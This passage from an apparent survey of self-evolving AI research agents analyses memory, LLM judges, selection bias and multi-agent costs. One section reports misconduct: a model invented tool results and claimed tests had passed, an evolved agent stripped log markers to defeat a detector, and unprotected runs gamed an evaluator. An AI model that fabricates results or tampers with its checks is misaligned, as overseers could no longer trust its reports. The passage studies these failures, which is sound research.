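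Lyu and colleagues tested the ideas memory by comparing the full system with a version that lacked it. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, preferred the full system's ideas in 80 per cent of comparisons for novelty and 83 per cent for feasibility. Removing only the record of failures hurt feasibility most, which is consistent with the record steering the researcher away from dead ends. But the judge assessed feasibility only by reading the ideas, and nobody tried to carry them out. It also scored them on the same four qualities that decide the tournament: novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. Because the memory stores what wins on those qualities, ideas built on it would be expected to do well when judged on them again.

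Three human experts also preferred EvoScientist's ideas to those of four rival systems. The rivals differ from it in much more than memory, though, and the experts did not compare it with the version without memory, so their preference does not show how much memory helped. EvoScientist also wrote six papers for the AI Scientist track of a 2025 conference. The track accepted all six, compared with 26 of 82 submissions overall. No papers from the version without memory went through the same review, so this result does not isolate the effect of memory either.

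### AutoSci revises its own procedures

AutoSci stores knowledge too, but it can rewrite the skills and team arrangements that use that knowledge. Qian and colleagues classify EvoScientist as only partly self-evolving because it accumulates text but does not change its procedures.

AutoSci's memory is a set of linked text pages in two regions. The long-term region has pages for topics, papers, established background, concepts, methods and researchers. The active region has pages for the current project's ideas, experiments, manuscripts and reviews. Both pages and links have types, so a link can show whether a paper introduces or criticises a concept. An agent can therefore look up the methods connected to a topic directly, without relying on a keyword search.

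AutoSci gives every idea a status, which begins as "proposed", moves to "testing", and may end as "validated" or "failed". When a project finishes, the system copies its findings, failed attempts and unresolved limitations into the relevant long-term pages. It also keeps reviewers' objections and the outcome of any reply, so that later projects can use them at the writing stage.

Three commands revise AutoSci. "Dream" tidies the memory by archiving stale pages, merging related ones and proposing new links. "Forge" revises skills, and "morph" revises the templates that define teams of agents. AutoSci first collects signals, such as a user's corrections, a failed experiment or a reviewer's complaint, and looks for recurring patterns. If reviewers keep finding unsupported claims, "forge" can add a stricter evidence check to the writing skill. If an agent in a template repeatedly does poorly,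 "morph" can rewrite its instructions or cut its branch. Each update has a version, so a user can inspect what changed. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.7 in the published projects, stays fixed.

Qian and colleagues ran two projects from a research direction and a few seed papers to a finished manuscript. The first, on speeding up programs for graphics processors, took 27.3 hours. An automated reviewer gave its paper 6.3 out of 10 by the standards of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The second, on choosing targets for drugs that make cells break down a protein, took 22.6 hours and scored 5.8. The reviewer called that paper a transparent negative result that lacked important comparisons.

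These projects show that AutoSci can build a structured memory and finish a project with it, but not that the memory improved the work, because Qian and colleagues report no run without it. The graphics-processor project's ablation found that performance measurements helped the agent write faster programs, but it did not test AutoSci's memory. Qian and colleagues also report no later project that started from an earlier one's memory, although reuse across projects is the main purpose of the design. They acknowledge that evaluation remains underdeveloped and suggest collecting benchmark tasks from the work of real users.

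### Two systems for biology

BioMedAgent, which appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in March 2026, analyses biomedical data for people who don't program. The Chinese Academy of Sciences announced it in *Chinese Scientists Develop an AI Agent for Biomedical Data Analysis* (2026), and its developers work mainly at the academy's Institute of Computing Technology. BioMedAgent explores bioinformatics tools interactively and retrieves memories of earlier work when it chains the tools into a workflow. It gains experience of using the tools, but their purpose stays the same. A lesson about a tool should transfer better than a lesson about one dataset, because a program that aligns DNA sequences, for example, expects the same file formats and options in every study.

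BioMedAgent's developers evaluated it on BioMed-AQA, their own benchmark of 327 biomedical data tasks. Its success rate depends on the language model, the tools and the memory together. Measuring the memory's contribution would require comparing the same agents with and without retrieval, on tasks unlike those that produced the memories.

In *Self-evolving AI agents for protein discovery and directed evolution*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present VenusFactory2, which finds and improves proteins in response to plain-language requests. They describe the advance as a shift from static use of tools to workflows that the system composes dynamically. In an example from the project's documentation, AI4Protein's *VenusFactory2*, a user asks for mutations that would help a protein withstand heat. The agent downloads the protein's structure, scans possible mutations with a protein language model,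 scores their stability and returns a ranked list.

The system composes a new workflow for each request, using the expertise in its collection of more than 40 models and 11 databases. The documentation doesn't describe any memory of earlier requests. Users can train a protein model on their own data and keep it, but in that case a person decides what the system should learn. Composing workflows this way is useful planning, but it isn't cumulative learning unless something from one request improves the next.

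Tan and colleagues report that VenusFactory2 outperforms well-known agents on VenusAgentEval, which, judging by its name, is the group's own benchmark. A specialised system could beat general agents on protein tasks because of its tools alone, so this result is stronger evidence that VenusFactory2 is good at these tasks than that it evolves.

### Does the learning accumulate?

Legrand and colleagues acknowledge that Mimosa's archive has not been tested, because no ScienceAgentBench task reached the similarity threshold. This is a little surprising, since the 102 tasks come from only 44 papers and many of them must share a paper with another task. Either tasks from the same paper require very different work, or the threshold is too strict to be useful on a collection like this.

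The published success rate is easier to interpret because the archive was unused, so no task could benefit from a workflow developed for another. But this also means the results don't show whether a workflow that worked for one task is a good starting point for the next. If it is, using the archive could avoid much of the revision needed when each workflow starts from scratch. Otherwise, Mimosa might use its ten iterations to repair a design that suits a different problem.

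A direct test would give two copies of a system the same sequence of *n* tasks. One copy keeps its memory throughout, and the other starts each task with an empty one. The average gain from memory is then

*G* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*s*ᵢ(*M*ᵢ₋₁) − *s*ᵢ(∅)],

where *M*ᵢ₋₁ is everything the first copy stored before task *i*, ∅ is an empty memory, and *s*ᵢ is the score on task *i*. A positive *G* would show that memory helps. If learning accumulates, the difference should also tend to grow as the sequence goes on. Because agents vary from run to run and the order of the tasks matters, the test would need several repetitions in different orders.

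Choosing the tasks is difficult because they have to be related enough for the system to retrieve something, yet different enough that the memory doesn't contain the answer. ScienceAgentBench's tasks aren't related enough for retrieval at Mimosa's threshold, and in EvoScientist's code test the memory may already contain the answers. *STELLA* presents benchmark gains with use as direct evidence of self-evolution, but a system that meets the same questions again can improve by remembering them, which doesn't show that it would improve on the unseen questions a laboratory needs it for.

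*BioMem* (2026) examines memory more directly, comparing five memory strategies across four language models on biomedical reasoning, clinical prediction and long conversations. It identifies three separate difficulties: finding the right evidence, keeping the information accurate, and using what has been found. In the conversations, memory did worse than giving the model the full record, although a method called HMRU narrowed the gap. None of these tasks involves evolving a workflow, but the three difficulties suggest why a larger memory might not help a research agent. The drug study's lesson about the moving pocket would not help if the search missed it, if a summary shortened it to "use snapshots", or if the docking agent read it and used a rigid structure anyway.

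### How a wrong lesson spreads

Suppose a system trains a model to predict whether compounds are toxic. It divides the compounds at random into a training set and a test set, and many in the test set are near-copies of compounds in the training set. This overlap inflates the model's score to 95 per cent. The judge approves the result, and the system stores a lesson: "Random splitting gives high accuracy on toxicity data." On the next toxicity task, the system retrieves the lesson, repeats the mistake and scores well again, so it now has two recorded successes for a bad method.

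If each later task retrieves the lesson with probability *r*, and the judge then approves the result with probability *a*, *n* tasks add about *nra* successes to the record. With *r* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.5, a hundred tasks add ten. These look like ten independent confirmations, but they all result from the same mistake. The true number could be higher, because each new entry makes the lesson easier for later searches to find.

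In AutoSci, repeated support strengthens a page of established background, and recurring patterns can trigger changes to a skill. A mistake that begins as a note about one dataset could therefore become a step in the standard procedure. Mimosa's archive has a related weakness because retrieval favours high scores, so a workflow that the judge overrated would have an advantage over one it scored correctly.

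Qian and colleagues recognise that errors in memory can propagate to future projects, so an AutoSci component called Trust Guard checks every entry before storing it. A conventional program first checks the entry's form, including required fields and links. An independent reviewer agent then checks whether the entry is supported by evidence and agrees with existing memory. Trust Guard can pass the entry, attach a warning, or block it until someone resolves the problem. The toxicity lesson would easily pass the check on form. It might also pass the reviewer, because the 95 per cent is a real measurement and the fault lies in how the system divided the data. Checking against existing memory helps as long as that memory is mostly right. Once the bad lesson is well established, Trust Guard may block a correct lesson that contradicts it.

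A project's recorded history can also be wrong. A figure in *AUTOSCI* shows the system choosing an idea for the graphics-processor project and dropping two others because their pilot plans cost too much. Qian and colleagues explain that this stage is "a demonstrative reconstruction", projected from the hardware the chosen idea used, and that no formal screening preceded the experiment. This is a reasonable way to illustrate a design, but if a system stored the reconstruction as history, a later project might avoid the two dropped ideas because of a pilot stage that never happened in that form.

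When a system wrongly records an idea as a failure, the mistake is probably harder to correct than when it wrongly records a success. EvoScientist treats a proposal as failed when the engineer agent finds no working code, even if the idea was sound and the engineer was at fault. The researcher agent then avoids that direction, so no new experiment corrects the record. An idea wrongly recorded as a success gets used again, which gives a person or a better test some chance of exposing the mistake.

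When someone does find a mistaken lesson, they also need to remove whatever was built on it. By then, the toxicity lesson has ten apparent confirmations and perhaps a revised skill that depends on them. Removing them all requires a record of which run produced each lesson and which lessons that run had retrieved. AutoSci's typed links and versioned updates could support this, but a system that stores only unlinked sentences would have to search for similar wording to find the derived lessons.

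## What tells the system that one workflow is better than another?

A self-evolving system improves only what its evaluator measures. The toxicity lesson in the previous chapter spread because the judge approved a score inflated by near-copies in the test set. A program that checked for near-copies or an experiment on new compounds would have revealed the mistake, but either would have required more resources than the judge.

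Besides judges, there are two main kinds of evaluator. An executable test is a program that checks the output against fixed requirements. A physical measurement tests the result in the real world, for example by making a compound and adding it to living cells.

| | Judge | Executable test | Physical measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | A few model calls per run | Hours of expert work to write the test, then very little per run | Materials, instrument time and waiting |
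| How a bad result passes | It looks convincing | It breaks a requirement that nobody wrote into the test | Noise or unrealistic conditions produce a signal |
| How a good result fails | It is surprising or badly explained | Its format differs from what the test expects | The sample was faulty or the instrument too insensitive |

The resources needed for each evaluation matter because a search requires many of them. Mimosa tries up to ten workflows per task, so a benchmark of 102 tasks can take about a thousand evaluations. No laboratory would synthesise a thousand compounds to tune a workflow. Designers therefore tend to guide the search with an evaluator that uses few resources and save the more demanding check for the end. The quality of the search is then limited by how well the first evaluator predicts the result of the final check.

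### Mimosa's judge

Legrand and colleagues define the score of a workflow as the plain average of four marks, each between 0 and 1:

*J*(*W*) = ¼ (*g* + *c* + *q* + *a*).

Here *g* is goal alignment (how far the run did what the task asked), *c* is agent collaboration (whether agents passed data to each other correctly and handled errors), *q* is output quality (completeness and formatting), and *a* is the plausibility of the answer. The judge has to cite evidence from the trace for its marks.

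Only one of the four marks, plausibility, concerns whether the answer is right. If a run gets full marks for the other three, a plausibility of 0.6 is enough to bring the average to 0.9, where Mimosa stops searching. The judge checks the answer against the correct one when it has it. Otherwise, it assesses whether the answer is logically sound and reasonable for the field, which is a weak substitute for checking correctness. If the docking agent in the drug study used the wrong form of the protein, it could still produce a list of compounds with binding scores in the usual range, and the judge would have little reason to mark it down. A correct but surprising result might get a lower mark.

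Claude Opus 4.5 both writes the workflows and judges them. Legrand and colleagues point out that the two roles use different material, since the judge reads what the executor model did, but they leave open whether using one model for both reinforces its own tendencies. They also acknowledge known biases in judges, including a preference for a model's own output and sensitivity to how the question is worded. For example, if the model treats a random split as a fair test of a toxicity predictor, it could write that split into the workflow and then approve the result. A judge from another company would help only if it made different mistakes.

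Legrand and colleagues do not measure how well the judge's scores predict success on the benchmark, leaving that to future work. They describe the judge as accurate enough "to drive convergence", but a search can converge on a wrong answer. Each final workflow should already have both a judge's score and a pass or fail from the benchmark, so they could probably make a first estimate of the correlation without new runs.

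The Mimosa paper responds to this worry by saying that the reported success rate never uses the judge's scores. A generous judge therefore could not have raised the 43.1 per cent directly, and any errors in that figure come from the benchmark's checks, which a later chapter examines. But this does not show that the judge is a good guide. A scientist with a new problem has no benchmark program to run, so the judge's score is the only evidence Mimosa can offer that its workflow worked.

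Legrand and colleagues also argue that the judge must be useful because revision improved the success rate. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 32.4 to 43.1 per cent, or about 11 tasks. With GPT-4o it rose by about three tasks, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell by about one. Each result comes from a single run. The DeepSeek gain is fair evidence that the judge detects some failures, but these could be mostly crashes and missing files, which are easy to see in a trace. With Haiku, the code became more similar to the reference solutions (from 0.773 to 0.885 on a similarity score with a maximum of 1) but did not solve more tasks, as one might expect if the judge rewards work for looking right.

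### How often are judges right?

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to decide. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested a judge on tau2-bench, a benchmark of agents that use tools while dealing with a user. The judge gave the same verdict on 98.2 per cent of repeated readings, but it matched the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Averaging several answers from such a judge would barely help, because it makes the same mistakes each time.

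Judges do much better with narrow questions. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) broke 50 tasks into detailed requirements and compared a judge with human reviewers on 941 decisions. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 3.6 per cent of them, and two runs of the judge disagreed on 3.3 per cent. It is much easier to judge whether an agent saved a table under the required name than whether an answer is plausible, and Mimosa's four marks are closer to the second kind of question.

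Human judgments of research are also an unreliable standard. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared just ten pairs of AI-written research reports without knowing which method had produced them. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68 per cent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58 per cent of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found something similar for experiment planning. Its judge's scores had rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 with those of two annotators, who were volunteers from the research team's own laboratory. The annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.65 with each other (1 would mean identical rankings).

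A judge can be about as good as an expert at reading a report, but that is of limited value when experts barely agree with each other. Neither can tell from the report alone whether the compound binds.

A weak evaluator can still be worth using. *Reward Engine* (2026) used a fixed scoring rule to choose among several attempts at open-ended tool-use tasks. On two benchmarks, this recovered 26 and 39 per cent of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the best attempt.

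### Picking the luckiest workflow

Even a judge with no bias will mislead a system that keeps the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose ten workflows all have a true quality of 0.60, and each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10. The errors average out to zero across the ten, but the system keeps only the best score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so

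expected best score = 0.60 + 1.54 × 0.10 ≈ 0.75.

The log would show an improvement of 0.15 even though no workflow is better than any other.

Running the winner again removes the bias from picking the highest score. The error in a fresh run is independent of the error that made the workflow win, so the expected score is 0.60. A single fresh run is still noisy, but the average of four has a standard deviation of only 0.05. An average near 0.75 would then be good evidence of real quality, because it would be three standard deviations above 0.60. This average must exclude the original score, which the system selected for being high. Checking whether the search found a better workflow would take four extra runs, a modest 40 per cent addition to a ten-run search.

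Fresh runs remove only random error, however. If the judge consistently overrates random splits, it will overrate them in every fresh run too.

Real workflows differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as

(1 − *h*²) · *σ* · *κ*,

plus a further term that disappears when the system scores candidates on a fresh set of examples. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured scores, *κ* is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws (1.54 for ten), and *h*² is the share of the variation that reflects real differences. With ten equal workflows *h*² is zero, and the whole lead is luck. If true quality varies as much as the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.10 each, *h*² is one half and *σ* is about 0.14. The best of ten then leads the average by about 0.22, of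 which half is real.

Accepting only improvements makes the problem worse when most changes are harmful. A mutation that truly lowers quality by 0.10, measured with noise of the same size against a known baseline, will look like an improvement 16 per cent of the time. In those cases, by the same paper's calculation, the measurement overstates the mutation's effect by about 0.15 on average, so a loss of 0.10 appears in the log as a gain of about 0.05.

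An incumbent that scored too high by chance also blocks better workflows. Suppose the incumbent's true quality is 0.60 but its recorded score is 0.75, and the next candidate's true quality is 0.70. The candidate wins only if it scores more than 0.05 above its true quality, which happens about 31 per cent of the time. Mimosa never scores the incumbent again, so it would reject this real improvement about two times in three. This may be part of why its gains run out.

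*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared two methods of finding reward functions for training learning agents: random search and CMA-ES, which concentrates new candidates around earlier successes. The best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 during the search, against 0.610 for the best random one. The paper then rescored three finalists from each method with fresh random seeds. All three CMA-ES finalists fell, by between 0.10 and 0.18, and all three random-search finalists rose. The best random candidate now scored 0.632 and the best CMA-ES candidate 0.596. Luck in the initial selection explains the falls but not the rises, and the paper cautions that the two groups used different sets of seeds.

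The Darwin Gödel Machine's larger test for its strongest agents also reduces noise. For an agent with a true success rate of 50 per cent, increasing the number of tasks from 60 to 200 cuts the standard error from about 6.5 percentage points to 3.5. But the 200 tasks include the original 60, so the final score still reflects some of the luck that helped the agent qualify for the larger test.

### Writing the test before the search

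If judges are unreliable and executable tests take too long to write, agents could write the tests. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) has agents do this before any search for a workflow begins. It uses tasks from MCPMark, a benchmark of agents working with files, databases and websites. MCPMark's creators reported that each task and its checking program took several hours of expert effort.

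VeriEvolve works in three stages:

1. One model reads the task and the starting files, and describes possible end results: correct ones, plainly wrong ones and near misses. A second model writes a program to tell them apart. VeriEvolve accepts the program if it passes at least 90 per cent of the correct results and rejects at least 80 per cent of the near misses.
2. The program is now frozen, and VeriEvolve searches for a better workflow. Each workflow has five steps, from understanding the task to tidying up the result, with several alternative instructions for each step. The search adds alternatives and tries new combinations.
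3. Where the program has accepted a wrong result from a weak executor model, VeriEvolve compares that result with a strong model's. It turns the differences into new test cases and revises the program, which must still give the right verdict on every earlier case. The revised program is then frozen, and the search starts again.

Freezing the program keeps the scores comparable. If the test could change during a search, a score might rise only because the test had become easier.

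One task asks the agent to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in each empty folder. The first checking program looked in only five of the eight empty folders. The weak executor, GLM-5.2, skipped the other three and still passed. Comparing its result with the strong executor's revealed the missing folders, and a three-line revision added them to the checking program. GLM-5.2 then found a workflow that completed the whole task.

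On 30 file-management tasks, the search raised GLM-5.2's successes from 6 to 18 and those of Claude, the strong executor, from 27 to 30. Success was judged by MCPMark's own checks, which the models never saw. GLM-5.2 gained twelve tasks and lost none, which is very unlikely to be chance. Claude's gain of three is weaker evidence, because if each changed task were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

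The model-written tests were good but incomplete. Li and colleagues ran the original versions on 122 distinct results that agents produced later, and the verdicts matched MCPMark's on 113. The tests wrongly passed three results and wrongly failed six. The sample favours results that the tests had already scored highly, so the rate of agreement isn't a neutral measure of accuracy.

Li and colleagues also did not test simply giving the executor the same number of attempts, so some of GLM-5.2's gain may come from repeated tries. They ran each condition only once. A good test also does not guarantee a solution. On 15 database tasks with usable tests, both executors solved the same three and failed the other twelve. The search on the file tasks was also fairly expensive. Each extra task that GLM-5.2 solved took about 2.8 million executor input and output tokens, plus $2.60 for the model that revised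 the workflows.

These results come from tool use, not science, in a setting that Li and colleagues call deliberately favourable. Inspecting files can confirm that a folder has been copied but not that a compound will bind to a protein. VeriEvolve also needed MCPMark's expert-written checks to decide which tests were good enough to use and to find the three wrong results that passed. Li and colleagues examined a substitute that flags any accepted result differing from the strong model's. It would have flagged all three wrong results, but also 10 of the 18 correct ones.

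The method could still cover part of a scientific task. A program can check that no compound appears in both the training and test sets, that units match, or that an analysis has used every sample. Such a test could have kept the toxicity lesson out of memory if the model writing the test had included a check for near-copies.

### Letting agents revise the objective

VeriEvolve improves the test for a fixed goal. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGA, which lets agents change the numerical objective that stands for the goal. Its inner loop searches for molecules, materials or other designs that score well on the current objectives. In its outer loop, an analyser looks for problems in the best designs, a planner proposes new objectives, and an implementer writes the code that scores designs on them. Scientists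 can take part in both the analysis and the planning, comment only on the analysis, or leave everything to the agents.

To design a new antibiotic, SAGA began with objectives that included high predicted activity against the bacterium *E. coli* and low predicted toxicity. A version that could not change its objectives kept raising the activity score while its molecules became less like usable drugs. The full system's analyser found that drug-likeness was falling as activity rose, and that many of the top molecules contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner added objectives for both problems, and more of the later molecules passed the final evaluation.

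In a simpler case from chemical engineering, the task was to design a process for separating butanol from water, with purity as the only objective. The resulting design reached high purity but included equipment that did nothing for the separation, because the objective didn't penalize extra equipment. SAGA then added capital cost and material flow to the score and found simpler processes with nearly the same purity.

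In both cases, the revision fixed a bad objective by adding something the scientists had wanted all along. But the freedom to revise objectives can also hide a failure. If none of the compounds in the drug study stay in the pocket, an agent could shorten the simulation until some of them do. The score would rise, and the system would log the change as a refined objective. SAGA can also reduce an objective's weight, or cap its score, once the analyser decides that the designs meet it well enough. This prevents one property from crowding out the rest, but if the analyser is wrong, the system stops working on a problem it hasn't solved.

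One way to tell whether a revised objective fixes a problem or hides it is to keep a second set of measures that the agents can neither see nor change. Du and colleagues gave SAGA no access to the final evaluation metrics during its runs. If a revision raises the agents' own score while the hidden measures stay flat or fall, it has probably made the task easier rather than improved the designs. It also helps to score the old and new designs under both versions of the objective, because scores from different formulas can't be compared directly. Some revisions can't be judged immediately. In one antibiotic run, SAGA postponed strict chemical requirements to focus on activity first, which is reasonable only if the requirements are restored later.

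Many of the hidden metrics were predictions from computer models, so the physical tests are stronger evidence. Du and colleagues made SAGA's top 28 antibiotic candidates. Four blocked more than 80 per cent of bacterial growth, but at a fairly high dose and with an added substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to cross. Only one of the four showed minimal toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. Du and colleagues describe this compound as a starting point that still needs better potency and permeability. A growth test in a dish is much closer to the goal than a predicted score, but it is still a proxy for curing an infection.

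The team also tested 24 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) designed to bind PD-L1, a protein that some tumours use to evade the immune system, and three of them bound. SAGA's combined score separated these three from the rest (*p* = 0.03), but no single standard metric did. This is the most direct evidence that revising an objective can make it better at predicting experimental results, though with only three binders the finding needs to be repeated on other targets.

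The measurements came after the search, so they did not guide it. SAGA needs objectives that a computer can calculate. Du and colleagues say that problems without such objectives would require feedback from experts or an automated laboratory.

### Raising the score by defeating the check

An evolving agent may also interfere with the check. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a case from a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When given very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, without running the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The team set the system to evolve agents that would stop doing this, and scored them from 0 to 2.

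To detect invented tool calls, the team's software added markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as finding and removing invented results. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers from the log, against its instructions. The detector therefore found nothing, although the model was still inventing tool calls.

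The agent need not have intended to cheat. The altered code looks like an ordinary change to the log's format, and the search would favour any change that raised the score, whatever the reason. The agent could not see the checking functions, and the team found that gaming was more frequent when agents could. Hiding a check therefore helps, but this agent could still edit the log that the check relied on. The score alone would have ranked the wrong agent first, but the team discovered the problem because the archive keeps every modification.

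Zhang, Gu and colleagues built a stronger barrier into AEvo. AEvo's agents can submit candidates but can't inspect the evaluator, reach hidden test material or write official scores. On a task to speed up a program on a simulated processor, the full system completed its 100 rounds without gaming the evaluator. When the team removed the protective layer, two of three runs ended in gaming and produced no valid result. That layer also organised the search history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of protecting the evaluator, and three runs are very few.

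This kind of barrier protects the evaluator from tampering, but it doesn't correct for requirements that the evaluator leaves out. The version of SAGA with fixed objectives followed its scoring functions exactly, without altering them, and still produced molecules that a chemist would reject.

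## Do evolved workflows beat a single agent on the same budget?

With DeepSeek-V3.2 running the agents, Mimosa's evolved workflows solved five more of ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks than a single agent did, at 34 times the cost. A gap that small could easily be luck, and Legrand and colleagues did not test what the single agent would have achieved with the same money. Experiments outside science suggest that teams of agents improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others, and that one agent can often carry out a well-designed workflow alone.

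### Mimosa against a single agent

Legrand and colleagues compared three arrangements. A single agent received the task and every tool. A one-shot team carried out the meta-orchestrator's first workflow. An evolved team started the same way but had up to ten rounds of revision. The single agent could take 256 steps and each team member 64, so in any one run a team of four had the same total step limit as the single agent.

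| Executor model | Single agent | One-shot workflow | Evolved workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.2% at $0.05 | 32.4% at $0.38 | 43.1% at $1.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8% at $0.56 | 18.6% at $1.00 | 21.6% at $3.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8% at $1.46 | 31.3% at $2.20 | 30.3% at $7.80 |

Each entry gives the success rate and the average cost per task. None of these models is still at the frontier, and the results may not carry over to stronger ones.

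GPT-4o and Haiku did badly alone, improved greatly with a first workflow, and gained little or nothing from evolving it. DeepSeek did well alone, did worse in a one-shot team, and beat the single agent only after the team was revised. Legrand and colleagues suspect that short subtasks help models that follow instructions poorly and disrupt those that follow them well. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

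Dividing cost by success rate gives the cost per solved task. The one-shot team was the cheapest arrangement for GPT-4o, at about $5 against $15 for the single agent, and for Haiku, at about $7 against $19. For DeepSeek, the single agent cost 13 cents per solved task, against $3.94 for the evolved workflow.

### Could the gaps be luck?

DeepSeek's 43.1 per cent is 44 tasks and its 38.2 per cent is 39. A success rate *p* measured on *n* tasks has a standard error of

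√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which is 4.9 percentage points for the evolved workflow and 4.8 for the single agent. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be √(4.9² + 4.8²) ≈ 6.9 points. The gap itself is 4.9 points. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much nearly half the time.

The evolved workflow beats the one-shot workflow by a larger margin, 10.7 points, with a standard error of 6.7. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11 per cent of the time, so this result is also not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

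All the arrangements faced the same 102 tasks, so their results suit a paired test, which is often more sensitive. This test ignores the tasks on which two systems had the same outcome and checks whether the rest favour either system. In the best case for Mimosa, the evolved workflow solved every task the single agent solved, plus five more. If chance alone decided which system solved each of those five, the probability that all five would favour the same system is 2 × (½)⁵, or 6.25 per cent. The comparison with the single agent therefore can't reach significance at the 5 per cent level on an exact two-sided test, whatever the individual results were.

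For the one-shot workflow, the answer depends on those results. The gain passes the threshold if evolution gained 18 tasks and lost 7 (a probability of 4.3 per cent), but not if it gained 19 and lost 8 (5.2 per cent). Legrand and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so their results don't show how much the totals vary between runs. With independent samples, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 4.9 points would require about 1,600 tasks per arrangement.

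With the other two models, the one-shot team solved more tasks than the single agent, about 15 more with GPT-4o and 24 more with Haiku. These gaps are 3.4 and 4.4 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to luck, but teamwork may not be the cause.

### Software, a stronger designer and more money

The agents in Mimosa had to install their own scientific software, while the benchmark's published baselines ran in environments where it was already installed. GPT-4o's published success rate is 22.6 per cent, against 3.8 per cent for Mimosa's single agent. The evolved GPT-4o workflow reached 21.6 per cent at $3.50 per task, so it seems to have done about as well as a simpler system does with the software already in place. The published rate also benefits from taking the best of three attempts, selected using the benchmark's own scoring, which a scientist with a new problem wouldn't have.

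Legrand and colleagues accept that the improvement from one agent to a team combines better handling of the software with the benefits of dividing the task. They think the comparison between one-shot and evolved workflows avoids this problem, because both had to install everything. Both did, but the evolved workflows also had ten rounds of revision, which gave them more chances to fix a failed installation. Part of the gain from evolution may therefore have nothing to do with how the agents divided the scientific work.

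The teams also had help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which read each task, divided it into steps and wrote the instructions. In the evolved version, it also commented on every run. The single agent had a standard prompt much like the one each team member received, but no plan from Opus. Haiku's rise from 8 tasks to 32 might come mostly from Opus's planning. Giving the single agent Opus's plan as text would test this at little expense.

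Running the whole benchmark cost about $5 with the single DeepSeek agent and $173 with evolved workflows. The second figure includes the cost of using Opus as designer and judge. Legrand and colleagues did not track that cost separately and expect it to be minor, though it could be a considerable share when the executor is as cheap as DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's price per token is a small fraction of that of o1-preview, an older OpenAI reasoning model that held the best published score. But Mimosa's evolved workflow used so many more DeepSeek tokens that it was the more expensive of the two. With a simple method in which the model debugs its own code, o1-preview solved 42.2 per cent of tasks at $0.64 each. It solved one task fewer than Mimosa for well under half the cost, although it had the benefit of installed software and the best of three attempts.

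### The missing control

The $1.70 that Mimosa spends on evolving a workflow would pay for 34 attempts by the single DeepSeek agent. Suppose the agent has only a 5 per cent chance of solving a particular task each time. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 34 would be

1 − 0.95³⁴ ≈ 0.83.

Real attempts are less varied than this, because an agent that misreads a task once may misread it every time.

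More attempts are useless without some way to choose among them, since picking one at random leaves the expected success rate at 38.2 per cent. Let *C* be the percentage of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds, and let *r* be the share of the gap between random and perfect choice that a selector recovers. The success rate is then

38.2 + *r*(*C* − 38.2).

The scoring rule in *Reward Engine*, described in the previous chapter, recovered 26 and 39 per cent of that gap on two sets of tool-use tasks. At those rates, a selector would match Mimosa's 43.1 per cent if *C* were 57 or 51 per cent, respectively. *C* is unknown because DeepSeek ran only once per task, but both figures seem possible for an agent that solves 38 per cent of tasks at the first attempt.

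The same budget has to cover the cost of the selector. Mimosa's own judge would be the natural choice, because the evolved workflow also depends on it. Setting aside half of the budget for judging would still leave the single agent 17 attempts. If the single agent matched the evolved workflow, revising the team would have added nothing beyond extra attempts. A variant of the test could show the single agent the judge's comments before each new attempt, to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of rearranging the agents.

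### When teams help and when they hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns and reviews the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and debate. The single agent and the teams had the same tools, task prompts and maximum total number of reasoning rounds, so each team member had fewer rounds than the single agent.

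| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

These are changes relative to the single agent's score, so the best result in finance is a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. The average change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3 per cent.

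The execution traces suggest why the finance and planning results differed so much. In a team analysing a company, one agent can read its filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations, and an orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in turn covered less. The Minecraft planning tasks ask for an object such as a stone wall, which a single agent makes by looking up the recipe, placing the ingredients and crafting it. A centralised team had separate agents research the recipe and check the inventory, though every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its limited budget on messages about a task that needed only a few steps.

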